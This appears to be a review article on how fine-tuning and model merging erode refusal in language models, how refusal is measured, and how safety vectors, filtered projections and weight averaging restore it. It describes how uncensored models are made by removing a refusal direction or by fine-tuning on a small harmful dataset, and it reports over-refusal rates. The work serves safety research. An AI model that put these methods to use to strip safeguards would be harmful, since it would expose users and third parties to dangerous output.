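# Restoring refusal in merged and fine-tuned language models, and measuring it by string match or by judge

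## Refusal, fine-tuning and model merging

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train chat models to follow instructions but refuse requests that could lead to harm. An *aligned model* is one trained in this way.

Many aligned models have public weights, so anyone can download and change them. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, such as medical questions or computer code. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. Both can weaken refusal, even when nobody intends it. Researchers have proposed ways to restore refusal, and they usually report success as a percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on how refusal is defined and on who or what classifies the responses.

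### How a model learns to refuse

Models acquire refusal late, in the post-training that follows their first pass over huge amounts of text, as von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, describe. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers mix ordinary instructions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, then adjust the weights θ to minimise

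$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where x is a prompt, y the target answer, and π the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. Nothing in the formula mentions harm. The model learns to continue certain prompts with words such as "I'm sorry", and it carries the habit over to prompts that resemble them.

Adding a small number of refusals to the training data can make a model refuse most harmful prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples. Two models, with seven and eight billion weights, then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and a smaller one refused more than 75%. The same models also refused over 20% of prompts that only looked harmful, a mistake called *over-refusal*. "How to kill a python process", for example,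 looks harmful but is about stopping a computer program. Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes. Training on one prompt changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the two affect the weights, and harmful prompts and their lookalikes stay similar in this way throughout training.

Models trained on refusals without ordinary examples can learn to refuse benign prompts too. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a comparison method trained models only on about 700 refusals. Across 30 combinations of model and harm category, they refused 93–100% of harmful prompts and 18.6–99.2% of benign ones. Such a model would score nearly perfectly on a test that contained only harmful prompts.

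Developers also use preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared both with plain supervised fine-tuning on three models and found that the training method changes how a model computes refusal. So a repair that works on one aligned model may not work on another, even if the two refuse equally often.

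Some recent training aims for safe answers rather than refusal as such. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that points to something safer. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, and a curt refusal gets little because h is low. A harmless partial answer can get a much higher reward, so a model trained this way will often be safe without refusing.

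### What counts as a refusal

A *refusal* is an answer in which the model declines the request and does not then supply what the user asked for. Both halves matter. Suppose a user asks for an anonymous letter to frighten a neighbour. These invented answers show the refusal and its near neighbours:

| Kind of answer | Example | Declines? | Supplies the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I won't write a letter meant to frighten someone." | Yes | No |
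| Warning, then answer | "Frightening people is wrong. Here is your letter: …" | No | Yes |
| Deflection | "Quarrels between neighbours often start with noise. A mediator can help." | No | No |
| Inability | "I can't open the file you attached, so I don't know what to write." | No | No |
| Silence | (an empty reply) | No | No |

The second row is the hardest to label, because the warning can sound exactly like a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as fulfilling the request if it contains content that directly helps, even when it opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also classifies answers by what they do, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. The study sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 4% of cases the model supplied a recognisable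 part of what the prompt asked for, which a yes-or-no label can record only as refusal or compliance.

A deflection in the strict sense never says no, so a refusal with a helpful suggestion attached is still a refusal. Of the non-compliant answers that Li and colleagues collected, 55% offered help with something else and 39% gave such help, but 90% also said no in plain terms.

Von Recum and colleagues count a response as a refusal whether the model is unable to comply ("cannot") or unwilling to ("should not"). Here, only unwillingness counts. Wording does not reliably distinguish the two, since either kind of response can begin with "I cannot". A missing answer may not be caused by the model at all. In 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, a safety filter had blocked the request, so there was no answer to classify.

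Xie and colleagues, by contrast, count every response that does not fulfil the request as a refusal, including nonsense and answers that merely repeat the question. Under this definition, a "refusal rate" includes the last three rows of the table as well as the first.

### Task vectors and the merge formula

To see what merging does to refusal, it helps to treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers, a vector θ. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the *task vector*, the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

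$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

It records everything that fine-tuning changed. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common merging methods as a single formula. With an aligned model as the starting point, it reads

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\tau_i)$$

where λ sets how strongly each vector counts and f is whatever processing the method applies first. In plain task arithmetic f does nothing. The models must share an architecture, and in practice a common ancestor as well. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuned copies of one model tend to stay close enough for a mixture of their weights to work. If that ancestor has had no safety training, refusal is no longer in the first term. It sits in one of the task vectors, and its λ scales it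 like any other skill.

Four methods recur in the literature on refusal.

**Linear averaging** takes the mean of the models' weights, position by position. If N models share a starting point, the result is that starting point plus 1/N of the sum of their task vectors. Averaging an aligned model with one fine-tuned copy of itself therefore keeps half of the weight change from fine-tuning.

**SLERP** (spherical linear interpolation) blends the full weights of two models along an arc instead of a straight line. This preserves the length of the weight vector, which linear averaging shortens when the two models' weights point in different directions. But fine-tuned copies of one model barely differ in direction. When Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two copies of a small Gemma model in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, the weights were so nearly parallel that SLERP fell back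 to linear averaging.

**TIES** keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and sets the rest to zero. At each position, it then adds up the remaining entries across the task vectors, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the entries with that sign. Entries of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.3 have a positive total, so the result is 0.25, the mean of the first two.

**DARE** randomly deletes each entry of a task vector with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains, ten times as large, so the expected total stays the same. DARE-TIES then applies the TIES sign rule.

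TIES chooses each merged entry's sign from the sign of a sum, so one large entry can override several small ones. Choudhary and colleagues merged a copy trained to refuse with a copy trained to grade how harmful a prompt is. The refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer, and TIES kept its sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

The same formula also covers fine-tuning. With a single unprocessed vector τ and λ set to 1, the sum is the fine-tuned model. A merged model also differs from the aligned model by a single total displacement, however many parents it has, so the same repairs can be applied to both. A method can add a *safety vector* (the weights of an aligned model minus those of an unsafe counterpart) to either kind of model, or steer either with a *refusal direction*, which comes from the model's internal activations. The result is a *restored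 model*.

### Prompts and scores

To measure refusal, researchers send a model a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. Four sets of harmful prompts appear again and again:

- **AdvBench** holds 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings, by von Recum and colleagues' count. Every instruction is a command, none a question.
- **HarmBench** lists 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only: 200 direct requests, 100 requests set in a longer context and 100 for copyrighted text.
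- **SORRY-Bench** spreads 440 requests evenly over 44 topics, to correct the lopsided coverage of earlier sets.
- **WildJailbreak** offers some 262,000 examples for training models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past refusal. Its evaluation set has 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

**XSTest** and **OR-Bench** test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 hand-written prompts that look harmful but are not, along with a harmful subset for contrast.

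Answers are scored by string match or by a judge. *String match* counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot". A *judge* is a language model or trained classifier that reads the answer and labels it, most often as harmful or not. The *not-harmful rate* is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge does not label harmful.

Many papers instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that count as answered. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that its meaning differs between studies and even within them. It is the share of answers without a listed refusal phrase when measured by string match, and the share labelled harmful when measured by a judge. Ma and colleagues count a success only when two judges agree, and one of those judges alone gave rates 10 to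 40 percentage points higher than the pair.

### Whether the score tracks refusal

A measure has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychometrics, where a "construct" is the mental trait that a test is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 experts and found recurring choices of task and metric that undermine the claims based on them.

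Refusal may not be a single construct. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the HarmBench results of 81 models and found that one underlying tendency to refuse could not account for which models passed which items. Separate tendencies for direct requests, requests in context and copyright requests predicted held-out results clearly better than any single scale they tried. Two models with the same HarmBench score can therefore differ in what they refuse.

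For restored models there is a more basic difficulty. String match looks for refusal and a judge usually looks for harm, and these are not opposites. An answer can be one, the other, both on paper (a listed phrase followed by the harmful content), or neither. The gap between the two measures follows directly:

$$\text{not-harmful rate} - \text{string-match rate} = P(\text{no phrase, not harmful}) - P(\text{phrase, harmful})$$

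If a model answered 100 harmful prompts with 60 plain refusals, 25 garbled texts, 10 harmful answers, and 5 harmful answers that begin "I cannot recommend this, but", its true refusal rate would be 60%. String match would give 65%, because it would count the last 5 answers as refusals. A judge that makes no mistakes would label 85% of the answers not harmful, because the garbled texts are harmless too.

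The not-harmful rate is misleading mainly because of *incoherent output*, meaning text that is garbled, repetitive, empty or unrelated to the request. Such text is neither a refusal nor harmful, but it raises the rate as much as a refusal does. Xie and colleagues recorded an extreme case without changing any weights. One Mistral model fulfilled 67% of their harmful requests in plain English, but practically none when they encoded the requests with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. They attributed such drops to models that could not read the code and often replied with nonsense. Merging can damage a model so badly that even its harmless replies to unencoded requests may be nonsense rather than refusals, so Ma and colleagues report a capability score beside every safety score.

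## What merging and fine-tuning do to refusal

Ordinary training data can weaken refusal even when nothing in it is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained each on common instruction data for a single pass, then sent it 330 requests for things that OpenAI's and Meta's rules prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose in every case:

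| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more, perhaps because they make the weight updates larger and less stable. More passes over the data did not always raise the harmfulness score. Qi and colleagues suspect that an overtrained model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. If so, a lower score can reflect lost ability instead of recovered refusal.

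Adding refusals to the Alpaca data prevented only part of the loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 19.7% with 500 refusals added and 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 31.8% with none. Both results were still far above the original 5.5%.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with merging, where a single misaligned parent can make the merged model unsafe. They used Llama Guard as a judge to label answers to a fixed set of prompts. The subtitle leaves open whether a harmless parent can do the same.

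### One donor at a time

Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of parent. They started from three aligned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Into each they merged one donor at a time, either a copy fine-tuned on mathematics or a public "uncensored" copy whose maker had removed the refusal direction from its weights. Four merging methods and five values of λ, from 0.2 to 1, gave 120 merged models. Each one answered the 400 text prompts of HarmBench. The attack success rates below are averages over the four methods:

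| Aligned model | Unmerged | Donor | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20% | mathematics | 17% | 9% | 11% |
| | | uncensored | 26% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama | 17% | mathematics | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| | | uncensored | 19% | 30% | 54% |
| Mistral | 48% | mathematics | 51% | 65% | 65% |
| | | uncensored | 51% | 60% | 64% |

At λ = 1, plain task arithmetic reproduces the donor, so the last column also shows the effect of fine-tuning. On Qwen and Llama, the uncensored donor raised the rate steadily as λ grew. The mathematics donor lowered it at every λ.

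Merging Mistral with a mathematics model weakened refusal as much as merging it with a model built to comply. Ma and colleagues conclude that weakly aligned models lose refusal after almost any merge. Mistral also had little refusal to lose. Before any merging, it already scored in the same range as five of six public Qwen models that their makers had advertised as uncensored, which scored between 42% and 68% on the same prompts.

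Ma and colleagues attribute most of the fall on Qwen and Llama to the scoring of copyright prompts rather than to a gain in safety. These prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench's 400, and under the benchmark's own rule an answer to one counts as a success only if a program finds that it closely matches the protected text. Ma and colleagues instead used their two judges, which can label an answer unsafe even if it reproduces none of that text. When they later applied the official check to a sample of answers from unmerged models and mathematics merges, it flagged none of the copyright answers, whereas the judges had flagged 21%.

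So the unmerged models had not been reproducing protected text, and the mathematics merges had nothing to improve on those prompts. This explanation is arithmetically possible, since a fall of 40 percentage points in the judges' rate on copyright prompts alone would lower the overall rate by ten points. Ma and colleagues say "largely", so a small real gain on other prompts is still possible.

Results on three other aligned models also count against a general benefit. After a mathematics merge at λ = 0.6, Gemma-2-9B stayed at 2%, Phi-4-mini went from 12% to 14%, and Qwen2.5-14B rose from 8% to 14%. A model's score on fixed prompts did not predict how well it withstood deliberate attacks.

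### When several donors compete

The four methods in the grid gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and Ma and colleagues infer that the outcome depends on the donor rather than the method. But each of their merges had only one donor, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve.

The choice of method mattered much more in *Are we Merging the Right Models* (2026), where refusal came from one "safety expert" merged with experts in other skills. In models with four billion weights, TIES kept a refusal rate of 68.5% on HarmBench and task arithmetic kept 50%, both with experts trained for three times the reference duration. Simple averaging never exceeded 25%, however long the experts were trained. The study's explanation is that safety training makes large changes to a limited set of weights, which TIES keeps and averaging dilutes. Smaller models kept less refusal. The best result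 with task arithmetic was 30.5% at two billion weights and 10% at 0.8 billion.

Dilution can happen even without an unrelated donor model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged aligned models with their own pre-trained ancestors in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, and toxicity rose as the ancestor's share grew. This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because the test measured toxic language.

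### When refusal crowds out another skill

Merging can also preserve refusal but damage something else. Choudhary and colleagues found this with two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-weight model. The grading copy was trained on about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset to rate medical prompts for harm on a four-level scale. The refusal copy was trained on WildJailbreak. The researchers merged the two with equal weight, using four methods.

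The WildJailbreak training set was about 29 times as large, so they repeated the experiment with a refusal copy trained on only 9,000 examples. Where a cell has two figures, the second comes from this matched rerun:

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harm grades correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Grading copy | 0.8% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Refusal copy | 88.0% / 77.0% | 26.2% / 30.9% | 0.8% / 0.4% |
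| Linear merge | 81.1% / 58.8% | 19.0% / 18.1% | 12.7% / 10.5% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% / 58.8% | 19.5% / 18.1% | 12.9% / 10.5% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% / 69.2% | 25.7% / 20.9% | 0.6% / 0.4% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% / 29.2% | 27.1% / 7.6% | 0.8% / 20.0% |

With the full data, every merge kept most of the refusal but lost nearly all of the grading. They also kept the over-refusal, refusing 19–27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

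The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. They could have cancelled each other if they had pointed in opposite directions, which would give a similarity near −1. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the refusal vector's much larger size decided the outcome, because TIES and DARE-TIES favour large entries.

The linear merge kept only half of each vector, including the refusal vector, but still refused 81.1% of jailbreaks, not far below the refusal copy's 88.0%.

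The matched rerun only partly supports the explanation. Training on less data cut the number of large entries in the refusal vector about 40-fold, and refusal fell in every merge. But grading did not recover under linear averaging, SLERP or TIES. Only DARE-TIES reversed the outcome, with 20.0% of grades correct and 29.2% of jailbreaks refused. That merge refused both jailbreaks and harmless prompts almost exactly as often as the original Gemma, so it had lost nearly everything the refusal training had added.

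The model trained on the smaller set also refused less often, at 77.0% instead of 88.0%. The rerun therefore cannot separate the effect of the vector's size from the effect of weaker refusal behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues propose a cleaner test that scales the two full-data vectors to the same length before merging them.

A model that picked one of four grading labels at random would be right about 25% of the time, so scores below 1% cannot come from guessing. A model that reliably chose wrong labels would have to be able to identify the right ones. The most likely explanation is that most outputs were not valid labels. They may have been refusals or ordinary answers to the medical question. The original Gemma, which had never learned to reply with a grade, scored 0.3%.

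This weakens the claim that merging destroyed the recognition of harm. The linear merge's 12.7% could come from a model that wrote a label one time in six and was then right as often as the grading copy, or equally from one that wrote a label half the time and guessed. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four labels, whatever it goes on to write, could distinguish these cases. Until then, the safest reading is that the merged models mostly stopped grading, and nobody knows whether they could still tell the levels apart.

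It is similarly unclear how much less safe the grading copy became. Fine-tuning cut its refusals of jailbreaks from 28.7% to 0.8%, but a model trained to reply with a harm level may give one to every prompt, and such a reply neither refuses nor helps. In that case, the copy's perfect "compliance" on harmless prompts would mean only that it never declined, since Choudhary and colleagues define compliance as the absence of refusal.

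They also do not report whether they detected refusals by string match, by a judge or by hand, so the figure of 81–85% could include incoherent output. The results on harmless prompts put a rough limit on this. If garbled text counted as refusal and was equally common on both kinds of prompt, it could make up at most 19–27% of the answers, but this limit would not hold if jailbreaks produced more of it.

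### Public fine-tunes

The experiments so far used models that researchers had built or combined for the purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared models that other people had already published with the aligned model from the same family, before testing a repair based on a refusal direction. The safety score averages results on five sets of harmful prompts and rises as the model complies less often. A separate score falls as over-refusal increases. Three judges voted on each answer.

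In the Llama-3.2-1B family, eight models lost an average of 4.9 percentage points of safety. The average loss is 3.1 points without the family's pre-trained model, which never received the aligned model's instruction training. The four Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes gained 0.7 points on average. Among larger models, four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points and four of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3.

These averages hide large differences between models. In the table a minus sign means a worse score, in percentage points:

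| Fine-tune | Purpose or training data | Safety | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Llama) | conversation, with a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | removal of refusal | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Vikhr (Llama) | general instructions with reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
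| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | use of software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest gain in safety, but it also refused far more harmless prompts. Its fine-tuning seems to have made it refuse more often in general. Vikhr is a better example of a model that became safer, since its over-refusal hardly changed. Vikhr's published description mentions no safety training.

A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of the result. A model trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points, while one trained on harmful data lost 2.7 and one intended to remove refusal lost only 1.9.

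Part of the reason may be the test itself. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely, and these may have restored some refusal that the fine-tunes would lack in ordinary use. The aligned Llama model also scored only 55.8 out of 100 for safety, so its score had less room to fall than those of the models in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

The small averages are also uncertain because all three judges gave the same label to only 22.4% of answers across the whole study, so a difference of one or two points could depend on the choice of judge. Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones, so their averages describe this selection, not public fine-tunes in general.

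### Which conditions predict a loss

Ma and colleagues tried to predict the loss of refusal from the weights alone, before running any prompts. They found the directions in which the aligned Qwen model differed most from its uncensored copy, then computed how much of each donor's task vector lay along those directions. The share was about 0.1% for fine-tunes on mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law, and 99% for the uncensored copy. The second figure is high partly because the directions came from that copy.

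Other donors showed the limits of the method. The merges below all used task arithmetic on Qwen with λ = 0.6, and the unmerged model's attack success rate was 20%:

| Donor | Share of vector along the directions | Donor's own rate | Merged model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored copy that supplied the directions | 99% | 61% | 46% |
| Uncensored by a different edit | 32% | 68% | 62% |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.1% | 63% | 47% |

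The donor uncensored by further training looked as harmless as a mathematics fine-tune on this measure, yet merging it did as much damage as merging the donor in the first row. A donor's own answers predicted the damage better. All three donors complied with most harmful prompts before merging, and the merged models kept much of that behaviour. Another supposedly uncensored model scored 21% before merging, close to the aligned model's score, and merging it in did no harm.

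Han and Takahashi had no more success with activations. They measured the angle between each fine-tuned model's refusal direction and that of its aligned model, and found that it was only weakly linked to overall losses in safety, helpfulness and ability. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points in safety even though its refusal direction hardly changed.

The kind of training data had some effect on Qwen's refusal. Merging in a code fine-tune at λ = 0.6 raised the attack success rate from 20% to 24%, while merging in one trained on Alpaca raised it to 28%. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that general instruction data can weaken refusal, and it suggests that narrow technical skills may be safer to add. Mistral is a clear exception, since a mathematics fine-tune alone raised its rate by 17 points.

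In these studies, the most reliable warning sign of losing refusal is a donor that already complies with harmful requests. The second is an aligned model that refuses weakly before merging. When there are several donors, the relative size of their task vectors also matters, and a large refusal vector can cause over-refusal instead. The finished model still needs to be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts, because Qwen3-1.7B-FC would have looked like the audit's greatest success on harmful prompts alone.

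## Restoring refusal by adding, averaging or projecting weights

The methods that restore refusal with the least compute edit the weights once, after fine-tuning or merging, and add no compute per answer. One family adds a safety vector, another averages the weights with those of a safer model, and a third projects the harmful part out of a task vector before merging. Each relies on a reference model, and the result depends largely on how well that model isolates refusal from everything else.

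### A model with two weights

Suppose a model had only two weights, the first controlling skill at arithmetic and the second controlling refusal. The aligned model is (2, 1). Fine-tuning it on arithmetic produces (2.4, 0.7), which is better at arithmetic but refuses less. An unsafe counterpart, (2, 0.2), is as good at arithmetic as the aligned model but refuses much less.

The task vector is (2.4, 0.7) − (2, 1) = (0.4, −0.3), and the safety vector is (2, 1) − (2, 0.2) = (0, 0.8). The three repairs give:

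| Repair | Calculation | Restored model |
|---|---|---|
| Add half the safety vector | (2.4, 0.7) + 0.5 × (0, 0.8) | (2.4, 1.1) |
| Average equally with the aligned model | 0.5 × (2.4, 0.7) + 0.5 × (2, 1) | (2.2, 0.85) |
| Project the task vector off the second axis | (2, 1) + (0.4, 0) | (2.4, 1.0) |

Addition keeps all of the new skill but raises the refusal weight above the aligned model's 1.0, which in a real model could mean over-refusal. Adding 0.375 of the safety vector would have restored the weight to exactly 1.0, but in practice nobody knows how much refusal fine-tuning removed. Averaging restores half of the lost refusal but loses half of the new skill.

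Projection looks perfect here only because the example specifies which axis is refusal. Suppose the unsafe counterpart had been (1.2, 0.2), with less skill as well as less refusal. The safety vector would then be the diagonal (0.8, 0.8). Removing the task vector's component along that diagonal leaves (0.35, −0.35), so the restored model is (2.35, 0.65), which refuses less than the model did before the repair. Adding half of this safety vector instead would take the model to (2.8, 1.1), which also changes the skill weight that fine-tuning had set.

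### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced the best-known version of addition, RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic):

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

This method assumes that fine-tuning makes a useful change but also subtracts c times the safety vector. Adding back γ times the vector therefore leaves an error of (γ − c) times the vector. If γ is too small, refusal stays weak, and if it is too large, the model ends up with more of the safety vector than it had before fine-tuning.

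Bhardwaj and colleagues made the unsafe counterpart by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, which removes refusal and leaves most other behaviour alone. The pre-trained ancestor is less suitable because it differs from the aligned model in helpfulness as well as safety. The short fine-tuning run takes most of the computation. The same safety vector can then be added to any fine-tune of that aligned model in one pass over the weights.

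RESTA was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, code, or mathematics. The fine-tuning was either full or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each chosen layer. With GPT-4 as the judge and γ = 0.5, the share of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of questions, fell from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The paper's figures for each task give averages of 10.9% and 2.0% for full fine-tuning, which is still a large drop. For the LoRA result, the task vector was also thinned out first with DARE.

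RESTA lowered task scores only slightly, by an average of 2.4% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and 0.5% for fully fine-tuned models. It was less effective at restoring safety in other languages. LoRA models trained on Chinese or English instructions gave harmful answers to 53.6% of questions in Vietnamese, and RESTA reduced this only to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for Llama-2 itself.

On one set of questions, the repaired full fine-tunes gave fewer harmful answers than the original Llama-2 (0.65% against 1.51%). This could be the same overshoot as in the toy model, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, so it is unknown whether the repair also increased over-refusal.

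### Keeping only the part that matters for refusal

A real safety vector is never as clean as (0, 0.8). Training a model to comply with harmful requests changes other behaviour too, and adding the vector adds the reverse of those changes. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to filter them out in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, and subtract the result from the aligned model to get the safety vector δ.
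2. Run the aligned model on 128 other harmful prompts with its own refusals, and record the outputs of every linear layer.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which each layer's outputs vary most. Keep the top r directions as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Project each layer's part of δ onto those directions, and add the result to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\, U U^{\top} \delta$$

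The number of directions the method keeps varies by layer. If σᵢ is the strength of direction i, its share of the total squared strength is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ². The method keeps directions from strongest to weakest until their sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ passes a set fraction of the total over all directions. It therefore keeps few directions in a layer that handles refusals in a few. It can also give the strongest directions extra weight. In the toy model, a good projection would turn the contaminated vector (0.8, 0.8) back into (0, 0.8).

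The experiments mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, a harsher test than benign fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, judged the answers. The paper calls the resulting figure a "refusal rate", but it is the share of answers rated safe, so it appears below as a not-harmful rate. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench:

| Fine-tuning task | Measure | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
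|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | Accuracy | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| | Not-harmful rate | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Sorting questions into 10 topics | Accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
| | Not-harmful rate | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Answering medical questions | Overlap with reference answer (BLEU) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Not-harmful rate | 11% | 91% | 99% |

RESTA does far worse here than in its own paper. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues added the whole safety vector, twice as much as Bhardwaj and colleagues added. The result also depends on the model. On the news task with Qwen2.5-7B, RESTA kept all of the accuracy and reached a not-harmful rate of 99%.

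On the medical task, RESTA's restored model lost more than half of its overlap with the reference answers, so some of the 91% could be incoherent output instead of refusal. LSSF kept nearly all of the overlap, so incoherent output is less likely to explain its 99%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filtering more directly in a separate experiment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training against jailbreaks, which raised its not-harmful rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%. But its score on IFEval, a test of following harmless instructions, fell from 81.7 to 35.0, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the filtered part of the weight change to the original model, AdvBench still reached 98%, while IFEval stayed at 81.9 and reasoning at 68.5. A model that refused everything could not have scored so well on IFEval. However, IFEval's instructions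 do not resemble harmful ones, so the score is little evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that look harmful, which are the usual trigger for over-refusal.

When the filter used 16 harmful prompts instead of 128, accuracy on the ten-topic task dropped from 64% to 54%, but the not-harmful rate on AdvBench stayed at 100%.

### Averaging with the aligned model

Averaging needs no harmful data and no unsafe counterpart. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, mix the model from before fine-tuning with the one from after it:

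$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\tau$$

As the second form shows, this scales down the task vector τ. Setting λ = 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the fine-tuning. The method only requires trying a few values of λ.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on four tasks, using LoRA and three random seeds, and chose λ by task performance alone. A classifier called WildGuard judged the answers to the 330 harmful prompts of HEx-PHI. The aligned model had given harmful answers to 1.2% of them:

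| Task | Harmful answers, fine-tuned → averaged | Task score, aligned / fine-tuned / averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% → 6.4% | 0.61 / 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Medical advice | 38.9% → 4.1% | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Code | 11.7% → 4.3% | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Using software tools | 3.5% → 2.4% | 0.93 / 0.96 / 0.96 |

Averaging lost half of the new skill in the toy model but none here, even though the best values of λ were around 0.5 to 0.6. Real behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. Choudhary and colleagues' linear merge likewise kept most of its refusal with only half of the refusal vector. The method of averaging also mattered. On medical advice, SLERP and DARE left 24.3% and 23.4% of answers harmful, compared with 4.1% for the plain average.

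On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning for medical advice raised the share of harmful answers from 5.9% to 9.8%. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights cut it to 1.9%, well below both parents. Recovering the original model's refusals would not by itself explain this drop. The averaged model may refuse more than either parent, or it may answer harmful prompts less competently, and a harm classifier alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Farn and colleagues do not include over-refusal in their main results.

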